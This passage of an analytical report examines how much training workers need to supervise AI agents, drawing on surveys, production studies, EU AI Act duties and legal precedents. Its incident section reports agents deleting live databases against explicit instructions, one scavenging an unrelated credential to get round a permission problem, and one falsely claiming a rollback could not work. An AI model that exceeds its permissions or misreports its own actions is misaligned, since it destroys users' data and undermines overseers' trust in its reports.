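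AI tools can increase coding activity much more than they increase software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 working paper on more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive AI tools raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Human review may be one of the steps that limit releases. If so, a buyer who relies on the 180% figure will underestimate the work left for staff.

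Some preparation may take very little effort. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the projects that had adopted autonomous agents and checked whether they contained written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards and rules of behaviour. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, both those with instructions and those without worked faster, but complexity rose by 27% with instructions and by 53% without them.

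A team can write a few pages of instructions in an afternoon for everyone who uses the agent on a project. If the instructions caused the difference, they would be an easy alternative to training every user, though someone would still need to know what to write. But teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test. In a separate sample of company projects, they found that teams never revised 74% of their AI configuration files after first saving them, so many instructions probably fall out of date.

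### People missing from the records

Usage records tend to leave out people who fail. The collection by Baumann and colleagues omits sessions in which the user threw away all of the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public project. The recorded sessions averaged 73 out of 100 for success. If these missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

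Usage records leave out people who never try an agent, and there are many of them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that among people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation had used the agent in the four weeks to 11 June. Transcripts can't show why the rest didn't use it. Some had no use for an agent, some may have lacked permission, and others may have found the idea daunting. The people who need the most preparation may well be in that last group.

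Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex. In departments such as legal and recruiting, its share of the staff's AI output rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. This rise happened during a company-wide effort that included training sessions and regular feedback. Staff also had unlimited use and colleagues who understood the product, so training alone can't explain the rise. Still, OpenAI gave its employees training even though they knew AI unusually well.

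Johnston and colleagues measured how much people used Codex. In one week in June, nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at the same time at least once, while about two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one. If those users adopt OpenAI's habits, each will have several agents to supervise at once. The study did not measure how well people supervised Codex or count the errors they miss when running several agents.

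## Surveys and incident reports from companies that deploy agents

Usage records rarely show whether an employer prepared its staff before giving them an agent. Workers and managers can report this directly in surveys, but many recent surveys come from firms that sell training, skills tests or advice.

### Who gets training

For *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), Section, a US company that sells AI training to businesses, surveyed 5,026 office workers and gave them practical tests. Of these workers, 69% said their employer had taken some action on agents, such as providing a tool or using an agent in a business process, but only 16% used an agent themselves. At employers that had deployed agents, a third of staff had received training in using them. Overall, 62% of workers had received some AI training, and 17% of those had covered agents or automation, about one in ten of all workers surveyed.

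Executives were more than twice as likely as staff without managerial duties to have access to an agent, and five times as likely to have had training on agents. Executives who have been trained may overestimate how ready everyone else is. In the same survey, 57% of top executives said AI was widely integrated into their company's workflows, compared with 18% of staff without managerial duties.

Between April and June 2026, Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders at organisations that were at least piloting agents. Half said their organisation wasn't investing enough in preparing its workforce for AI. The consultancy BCG (2025) surveyed more than 10,600 workers in 11 countries and found that 36% of employees felt adequately trained in AI. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) reported that the use of agents in workflows had more than doubled, while oversight and accountability lagged "far behind the tech".

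How people feel about their training is a poor guide to what they can do. In an earlier survey by Section, carried by Business Wire, 10% of workers scored as proficient with AI, but 54% thought they were proficient. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were similarly confident even when they had missed defects.

Employers may find it easier to buy controls than to train people. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations have monitoring dashboards and 61% have approval processes. But an approval process depends on the person approving, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

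None of these figures separates training in supervising agents from other AI training. Section's survey would count a worker as trained after an hour of learning to write instructions for an agent. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue that most companies offer this kind of training, which teaches staff to get more out of AI but not to direct and oversee it. Both have an interest in the claim, since Ferrazzi coaches leadership teams and Smith heads research at Ferrazzi's firm. They offer no count of their own.

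Emma Wiles of Boston University found that people caught 18% fewer errors when she described the work as coming from an "AI employee" than when she attributed it to a chatbot. At that rate, reviewers who would catch 50 out of 100 errors under the chatbot label would catch 41 under the "AI employee" label. A vendor that markets its agent as a colleague may therefore weaken supervision through the description alone, and so increase the training its users need.

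### Why trained workers score higher

Section also scored each worker's AI proficiency out of 100. According to Enterprise DNA's *New Report*, workers at companies that had deployed agents averaged 47.5 if the company had trained its people and 33.1 if it had not. Enterprise DNA, which offers training in data skills, calls the difference a 43% "performance improvement" and a return that few other training investments can match.

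The gap doesn't prove that training raised scores, because companies chose whether to train. In a hypothetical example, workers at companies that are keen on AI average 50 points, workers at reluctant companies average 25, and courses make no difference at either. If 90% of trained workers and 32% of untrained workers are at keen companies, the trained group averages 47.5 and the untrained group 33. These averages are almost exactly the scores that Enterprise DNA reports, even though the courses in the example have no effect.

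Section's other comparisons make some such explanation likely.

| What the employer provides | Average score with it | Average score without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on agents | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Approved AI tools | 43 | 25 | 18 |
| A formal AI strategy | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| A full-time head of AI | 42 | 33 | 9 |

Much the same companies probably adopt each of the four measures. If each measure caused its whole gap and the effects added up, adopting all four would raise the average among a company's workers by 63 points, to almost 90. But workers whose employers provide agent training average only 44, and many of those employers presumably take the other measures too.

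The gap for agent training also shrinks when the companies compared are more alike, from 19 points across all employers to 14.4 among those that had deployed agents. So about a quarter of the apparent benefit seems to come from working at a company that adopts agents at all, and comparing still more similar companies might narrow the gap further.

Managers' attitudes matter as well. In its January edition, Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* found that trained employees were 1.5 times as proficient as untrained ones, while employees whose managers expected them to use AI were 2.6 times as proficient as those whose managers discouraged it. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the second compares more extreme groups. But managers who expect staff to use AI may also send them on courses, in which case some of the difference between trained and untrained employees would be due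 to their managers.

Training may still account for part of the gap, as the workshop in the French school suggests it could. Even if it does, the score is weak evidence of safe supervision. Section calculates it from how much people use AI, what they know about it, and how well they prompt and build automations, so a company could raise it by telling everyone to use AI every day. The knowledge part covers AI's limits and the safe handling of data, but the score does not count how many of an agent's errors a person catches.

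### What training sellers gain

Section ends its report by inviting readers to book a meeting. A firm that sells training benefits from finding a skills shortage, much as an AI vendor benefits from finding none. It can reach that finding without falsifying anything, by choosing how much skill counts as enough.

Only 5.5% of workers met Section's standard for proficiency. Another 73.5% were "Experimenters", who may use AI frequently but only for one-off tasks rather than repeatable workflows. This standard is reasonable for an employer who wants more automation, but it may rank workers in the wrong order for safety. Someone who gives an agent single tasks and checks each one could supervise it better than an "Expert" who has set up AI to monitor data and act unattended.

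Section also warns that 82% of workers could not identify an AI agent in a multiple-choice question. If the question had four options, random guesses would have been right about 25% of the time, compared with 18% for the workers, so the wrong answers must have been tempting. A worker also doesn't need to be able to define an AI agent to stop one from deleting a folder.

Workera, which sells tests of employees' skills, also reports a shortage of skills. It found that only 13% of employees were accomplished in agentic AI, and its chief executive told companies they needed "more than standard training", according to TechIntelPro.

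Comparing the claims of training firms and AI vendors could help a buyer judge how much training workers need to get results from agents, because the two groups have opposite interests on that question. The comparison is less useful for judging how much training workers need to supervise agents, because customers of both groups mainly pay for productivity. The training firm Section tells employers to ask before a rollout whether workers can use agents safely. But it also says that a programme mainly about "what not to do with AI" is at least a year out of date, and it recommends moving on to agent literacy, use cases and workflows. A company could follow that advice and raise its scores without its staff getting better at noticing when an agent deletes something it shouldn't.

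### How much checking working systems keep

University researchers have less reason to find a shortage. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents about how their systems work in practice. They concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial with real users, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. The fieldwork ran from April to November 2025.

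These teams reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened for 60 systems. Of those, 68% took at most ten steps, and 47% took fewer than five. With a limit of ten, the purchasing agent from the opening example would have paused at least eight times during its ninety steps. The pauses would have helped only if the worker had been shown the deletion during one of them.

People also did much of the checking. Among the 31 builders who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to confirm that the output was correct, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Even if these builders were a random sample, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Some interviewed teams combined the two methods well. An expert reviewed answers that the judge model scored with low confidence, and the team also checked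 a random sample of the high-confidence answers, which can reveal errors that neither the agent nor the judge flagged.

The people checking were often specialists. At one company, an agent recommended repairs to live computer systems and engineers carried them out. The company had designed the work around a qualified person, so the agent was far from a drop-in product. This arrangement also makes Section's figures look less alarming, because an organisation may not need to train everyone if it routes decisions to people who already know the subject.

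The builders relied heavily on restricting what agents could do. Pan and colleagues found agents that could read live systems but not change them, agents that worked in an isolated copy until their changes passed automatic checks, and agents that had only the user's access rights. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there would do less harm and experts were close by.

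Some work gave people little feedback to learn from. One team's agent prepared requests for insurance approval, and the team discovered errors only when they led to financial losses or delays for patients. An office worker supervising such an agent would have trouble learning from experience, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes, researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces, so even rough evidence is valuable. But Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all deployments. They surveyed people who build agents, not the people who check the agents' work, and did not measure how many errors the checkers caught. A company that buys Claude Cowork or ChatGPT Work may have no engineering team to divide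 the work into ten-step pieces.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are useful for showing how supervision failed, including what the user knew, what the agent could access, and which change would have prevented the damage. But they don't give failure rates. Ten deleted databases would be alarming in 1,000 agent runs and hardly noticeable in 100 million. Spectacular failures, and those whose victims have an audience, are also more likely to be reported.

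### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit, whose agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. This way of working is popularly called "vibe coding", and *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that Replit called itself "The safest place for vibe coding". Lemkin had imposed a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

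When Lemkin asked about it, the agent replied that it had panicked and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. A rollback did work, as Lemkin found when he recovered the data himself. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reversed changes to the database. A user who had read the guide, or who knew that agents misreport what they have done, would probably have tried a rollback immediately.

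Lemkin told Fortune that if he had understood how unreliable AI's statements could be, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. Training would have shortened the emergency but not prevented the deletion, because he had already given the correct instruction and more skill could not have made the agent follow it.

A technical barrier between the test version and the live database would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted this and blamed the company's product. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund.

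### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon was both the vendor and the deployer of the coding agent Kiro when an incident involving it interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Employees told the Financial Times that the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", as Sherwood News summarised the newspaper's account. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

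Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only the service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second event affecting its cloud business entirely false, though a spokesperson had referred to "these brief events" in a statement to Sherwood News.

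A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro "puts developers in control" and by default requests authorisation before taking any action. However, the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. Either would have been ordinary behaviour among Claude Code users.

A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever the engineer did. A second reviewer might have blocked it too, but Amazon made peer review mandatory for this kind of access only afterwards. It also added staff training, so it evidently thought a lack of knowledge was part of the problem.

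Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but an experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a working system to repair it, so permissions that are tolerable for such a person can be too broad for an agent. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, likewise describes the agent's actions as "central to the events", but the summary was AI-generated and adds no evidence to settle the dispute.

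### Outdated advice at Amazon's shop

Another Amazon incident is better evidence of the need for training. In March 2026, responding to press reports that linked AI-written code to outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that none of the outages involved such code and that only one incident involved AI tools. Fortune (2026) reported that in that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

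Here the agent changed nothing itself, and the engineer had a chance to check its advice. The engineer might have discovered how old the advice was by asking where it came from and opening the wiki page, as in the exercise Stegall sets for users of ChatGPT Work. Someone could also have removed the page, which would have protected every engineer.

Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI". It accepted some responsibility, saying that its systems had let an engineering team's "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. Internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to reporting that Fortune (2026) cites. If only one incident involved AI, the deletion may have corrected a mistake. It may also have protected a product that Amazon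 sells from blame. Boeing's emails gave its reasons for what to call MCAS, but no published message explains this deletion.

### PocketOS and the car rental firms

PocketOS makes booking software for small businesses, mostly car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or similar credential. It searched for another credential, found a token (a digital key) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

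Crane had reason to feel protected. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. Railway did document that wiping a volume would delete the backups stored on it. At first, the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

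The damage spread beyond the software business. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The people at the rental counters had never used the agent and could not have supervised it.

No one at PocketOS could have intervened in nine seconds, so training in how to review an agent's output would not have helped. A general course on agents probably would not have covered the permissions of a Railway token. The relevant skills were those of a system administrator, who might have kept a backup elsewhere and checked what the token could do before saving it in a file.

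Crane blamed Railway even more than Cursor. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. Crane wrote as an injured customer who had already contacted a lawyer, and he said little about his own company's decision to rely on backups stored in one place.

In a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system had processed it like any other. Even so, Railway recovered the data, made deletions reversible for 48 hours and began improving how customers limit tokens, according to daily.dev.

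The case also makes it harder to expect vendors to state what training users need. Cursor could accurately describe its editor, and Railway its tokens, without either company telling customers what might happen when an agent found a token. Buyers have to understand how the products interact, and no vendor is responsible for explaining that.

Crane mentions another Cursor user who asked the agent to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, applications and personal files. This closely resembles the purchasing worker's accident, and it involved ordinary documents. But Crane doesn't give enough detail to show what the user had been told or had allowed the agent to do.

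### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the person nearest it takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Boeing's criticism of the pilots after the MAX crashes is an obvious candidate.

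| Incident | Person nearest the agent | Where the company placed the fault | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer | Its own product | Separate databases, better rollback |
| Kiro | An Amazon engineer | User error in access controls | Peer review, staff training |
| Amazon's shop | An Amazon engineer | User error, made worse by its systems | Amazon denied adding new approval rules |
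| PocketOS | A customer | Railway said its system had honoured a valid request | Reversible deletions, work on token limits |

The Replit case doesn't fit, because Masad blamed the product. The PocketOS case fits poorly too, because Railway repaired its own system, even though its explanation could have led to the conclusion that customers must guard their tokens.

The Kiro incident partly fits this pattern. Amazon's label, "user error", directs attention to an engineer and away from a product that Amazon sells. But the engineer did have some control, having let Kiro make the changes, and a misconfigured role is a real mistake. Whether the engineer deserves the blame depends on who set up the role and who was supposed to check it, and "user" could mean either. The remedy is more informative than the label, because by requiring a second reviewer, Amazon acknowledged that one engineer's care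 was not enough.

The engineer who followed the wiki had more control than anyone else in these cases and could have checked the advice before acting on it, so blaming that person is less unfair. Amazon put some of the fault on its own systems.

Amazon blamed users in both incidents involving its own employees, while Replit and Railway changed their products after customers complained. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and publicity may explain the difference, since Lemkin and Crane both told their stories to a large online audience. A purchasing worker who lost a folder would have no such leverage, and the employer might conclude that the worker had failed to "check its work".

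Blaming "user error" also conflicts with claiming that users need little training, because it implies that they should have known the right setting. After the incident, Amazon said that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". A vendor that makes this clear before the sale has stated a training need and can fairly expect customers to meet it, but if it promises that the product is ready to use and mentions the settings only after an accident, users take the blame for something they weren't told.

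Companies also sometimes blame the agent, which can't pay for the damage. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects to accounts in which software "decides" or goes "rogue", because they don't explain how it got the power to do harm. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both wrote confessions, which made headlines and encouraged this reading. These confessions are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes a plausible account of its actions when asked, and the Replit agent's account included a false claim about the backup.

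Many companies have not decided in advance who should be responsible when an AI system fails. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) covers a Wharton study in which managers said this was unclear. An employer that leaves the question open can assign responsibility after an accident, when the person who was using the system is the easiest to identify.

### Missing access limits and missing training

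Missing access limits explain the harm better than missing training in three of the four incidents. Replit's agent could reach a live database from a test environment, Kiro had an overly broad role, and the agent at PocketOS found a key that gave it access to everything. In each case, a limit would have worked even if the user had been inexperienced, tired or away from the desk. Missing training is the better explanation only in the outdated wiki incident, where a person could have caught the agent's mistake before it caused damage.

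These cases support the vendors' claim that design can replace user training, although the vendors built some of the protections only after an accident. The methods were not new, because teams like those Pan and colleagues interviewed were already restricting their agents in similar ways in 2025.

Someone still has to set an agent's limits. Even at Amazon, which has run cloud services for two decades, an engineer ended up with the wrong access role. A purchasing department would need somebody to decide which folders an agent may open and whether it may change them. One trained administrator can do that for 500 users. At the ten hours and $60 an hour in the earlier purchase example, training the administrator would cost $600, while training all 500 users would cost $300,000. A vendor could then truthfully say that most users need little preparation, as long as it also told the buyer about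 the administrator.

Access limits are less useful when the job requires the dangerous action. The purchasing worker wanted the agent to remove duplicates, so the agent needed permission to delete. A delay like Railway's would make the deletion reversible, but only if someone noticed in time. If the legal team opened its folder once a week, then about five times in seven a 48-hour delay would expire before the team noticed the folder was missing. A month's delay would give the team at least four chances to notice.

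## Laws and court rulings on who must prepare users

Regulators set the training that pilots must complete before flying a new version of an airliner, but no comparable minimum applies when an employer gives its office staff an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to setting one, though most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. In the United States, the main legal risks for sellers are lawsuits over injuries and action by agencies that police advertising.

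### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that already requires companies to prepare the staff who use ordinary office agents. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), from 2 February 2025 vendors (called "providers" in the Act) and deployers had to take measures to ensure, to the best of their ability, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

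The EU has since weakened that duty. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that governments merely encourage companies to promote AI literacy, but the European Parliament and the member states kept a duty on companies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter version did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

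Article 4 requires each company to support the AI literacy of its own staff and of others who operate AI on its behalf. Anthropic must therefore support its own employees' literacy, and the purchasing worker's employer must support that worker's. Because Article 4 gives the vendor no duty to its customers' staff, the vendor gains as much as before from saying that its product needs little training. The softer wording also makes it easier for a buyer to accept a low training estimate without asking for evidence.

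AI literacy is also a modest goal. The Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers what people need for "an informed deployment of AI systems" and an awareness of the risks. A worker could know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files and still fail to notice a deleted folder. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which addresses the article's original wording, warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The trial in which Estonian students read a text about ChatGPT's limits supports that warning. But employers now have a stronger argument that handing out the instructions is enough, at least until the Commission publishes the practical examples the amended article requires.

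The 2026 amendments also changed who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build an agent on their own AI model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and can fine them for breaking any provision that applies to them. National authorities supervise most of the companies that buy those agents. The office could therefore fine a vendor under Article 4 for neglecting its own employees' AI literacy, but not for leaving a customer's employees unprepared.

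### Duties that start in December 2027

The Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vendor and deployer | Support the AI literacy of their own staff | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 | Vendor of a high-risk system | Supply clear instructions for use | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
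| 14 | Vendor of a high-risk system | Design the system so that people can oversee it | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions and assign competent, trained overseers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both sets of duties in the 2026 amendments, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. By October they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Vendors still have no official standard for showing that people can oversee a product.

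Under Article 13, the instructions must describe a system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. A vendor doesn't have to state how many hours of training users need or show that typical users can catch errors. Article 9, on managing risk, requires the vendor to first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain, and provide deployers with information and, "where appropriate", training. The vendor must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. Putting design before training fits the evidence from the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, where a limit on access would have prevented more harm than a training course.

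Article 14 concerns the person overseeing the system. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, the vendor must enable that person to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it when necessary. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and making users aware of it is a weak defence. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether lawmakers should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also argue that the bias depends on how the system is designed and the setting in which people use it. A vendor could put a notice about over-reliance on every screen and still design an approval prompt that encourages users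 to click quickly.

The deployer's duty is more concrete. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. That wording covers several of the conditions Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight. But a deployer can only judge what training is "necessary" if it knows how the system fails, and it depends on the vendor for much of that information.

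Together, these articles give a vendor a reason to be vague about training. If it specifies in the instructions that overseers need ten hours of training, its customers have to pay for that, whereas asking for "suitably trained staff" sounds responsible and leaves customers to work out what it means. An authority could object that such an instruction is unclear, but no one has yet tested how strictly authorities will read the rule.

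### Which agents the high-risk rules reach

Most of what office and coding agents do is outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling safety in transport or surgery among its examples of high-risk uses. It does not list matching invoices, preparing slides or writing ordinary business software, although an agent can do expensive damage in any of these tasks. The purchasing worker's employer would have only the literacy duty in Article 4.

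However, another office could use the same agent to sort CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat a product as high-risk if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's examples or general pitch promote them. The law already supports this approach, because a system's "intended purpose" depends partly on the vendor's sales material.

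If the final guidelines keep this paragraph, it could change how vendors sell agents. A company that advertises an agent for every kind of work would risk taking on all the duties for high-risk systems, including those on design and instructions that bear on supervision. A vendor could not avoid these duties by adding an approval step, because the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. But the guidelines are not binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

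A careful vendor can still pass much of the burden to its customer. If the vendor excludes recruitment in all its material and a firm uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the firm takes on the vendor's legal duties because it has changed the system's purpose. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor would normally have to tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes", but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A firm that ignores this restriction therefore has the weakest right to information about the agent's failures, even though it needs that information most.

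Agents already on sale when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors update agents often, so the exemption may not last long, but the parties could argue about which update was significant.

### What Congress changed after the 737 MAX crashes

Aviation regulators decide how much training pilots need, so a manufacturer can't win a sale just by telling the airline that its pilots will need little. That safeguard failed with the 737 MAX because the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set the minimum training without understanding MCAS. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020.

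Section 106 of the new law requires the FAA to review and verify a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as Boeing's four-second estimate of pilots' reaction time, before it lets the manufacturer's employees certify safety-critical features on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must also disclose to the FAA any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.

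Congress also told the FAA to examine the combined effect of changes to an existing aircraft, including their effect on training. That would make it harder for a manufacturer to present each change as too small to matter.

These reforms make a manufacturer's assumptions easier to check if the FAA has enough staff to do it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a finding that 25 FAA engineers and technical project managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on the agency's behalf. A year after the law passed, the committee was still urging the FAA to implement the limit on delegation. The committee relied heavily on whistleblowers, who are likely to focus on the agency's failures, but it could check the missed deadlines against the law.

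No official reviews the assumption that users of ordinary office agents will read a permission prompt before clicking. An equivalent of section 106 would require evidence like that from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved more than 86% of dangerous commands, before a vendor could count on the user as a safeguard.

### The hospital that bought a surgical robot

In September 2008 a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci robot, made by Intuitive Surgical. He had done two supervised operations with the robot, and this was his first unsupervised one. Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and avoid obese patients. Taylor was obese and had already had abdominal surgery, and the surgeon knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate. Taylor suffered serious complications and died about four years later.

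His estate sued Intuitive, arguing in part that the company had failed to warn the hospital. The trial judge told the jury to consider only whether Intuitive had adequately warned the surgeon, and the jury found for the company. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that a manufacturer must also warn the hospital that buys its product, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and needs to know the risks to set sensible requirements.

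The court's reasoning applies well to AI agents. An employer that buys an agent also decides who may use it, and a warning shown only to the user comes after that decision. The surgeon went ahead despite knowing about the advice, but a hospital with the same information could have required more supervised operations or excluded difficult patients.

In 2013, *The New York Times* reported that company emails disclosed in the lawsuit showed Intuitive's sales staff pressing hospitals to ease their requirements for new surgeons. Intuitive, like Boeing, appears to have treated customers' training requirements as an obstacle to meeting its sales targets. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that happened or whether Intuitive's warnings were inadequate.

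The ruling's reach is limited because the court was interpreting Washington's product liability law in a case about a medical device that had injured a patient. A company that loses files would more likely have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and that contract may cap what it can recover.

### How much supervision Tesla drivers expected

Tesla sells driver-assistance systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which require the driver to pay attention at all times. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers with those names and with a description of trips that would need no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla's website also said that the features required active supervision, but the department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the main claim and did not stop it from being misleading.

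An administrative judge agreed that Tesla had misled buyers, and the department adopted the decision in December 2025. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department instead gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. The company had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid a suspension. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding that its advertising had been false.

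Tesla changed a name it had used for a decade to avoid losing 30 days of sales in a large market. However, the case took more than three years, and Tesla could sell cars throughout. An AI vendor might change its product and its slogans several times before such a case ended.

Juries have reached different conclusions about whether Tesla's warnings were enough. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose car had hit a kerb while on Autopilot. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers the car could not drive itself.

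In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee admitted he was not watching the road, but testified that he expected the car to help if he made a mistake. The victims' lawyers blamed that expectation partly on Tesla's marketing. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

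The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

This verdict makes a seller pay for harm to third parties, and it shows that a user's carelessness doesn't always protect the seller. But the jury considered both the car's design and the warnings and didn't give separate reasons for each, so no one can tell how much of the award was for encouraging drivers to supervise the car too little.

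In another federal case, a San Francisco judge ruled in August 2025 that a group of California buyers could sue Tesla together over its claims that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

### The FTC and claims about AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising, including in several cases about AI products. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the agency can win without showing that the claim caused harm.

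- DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
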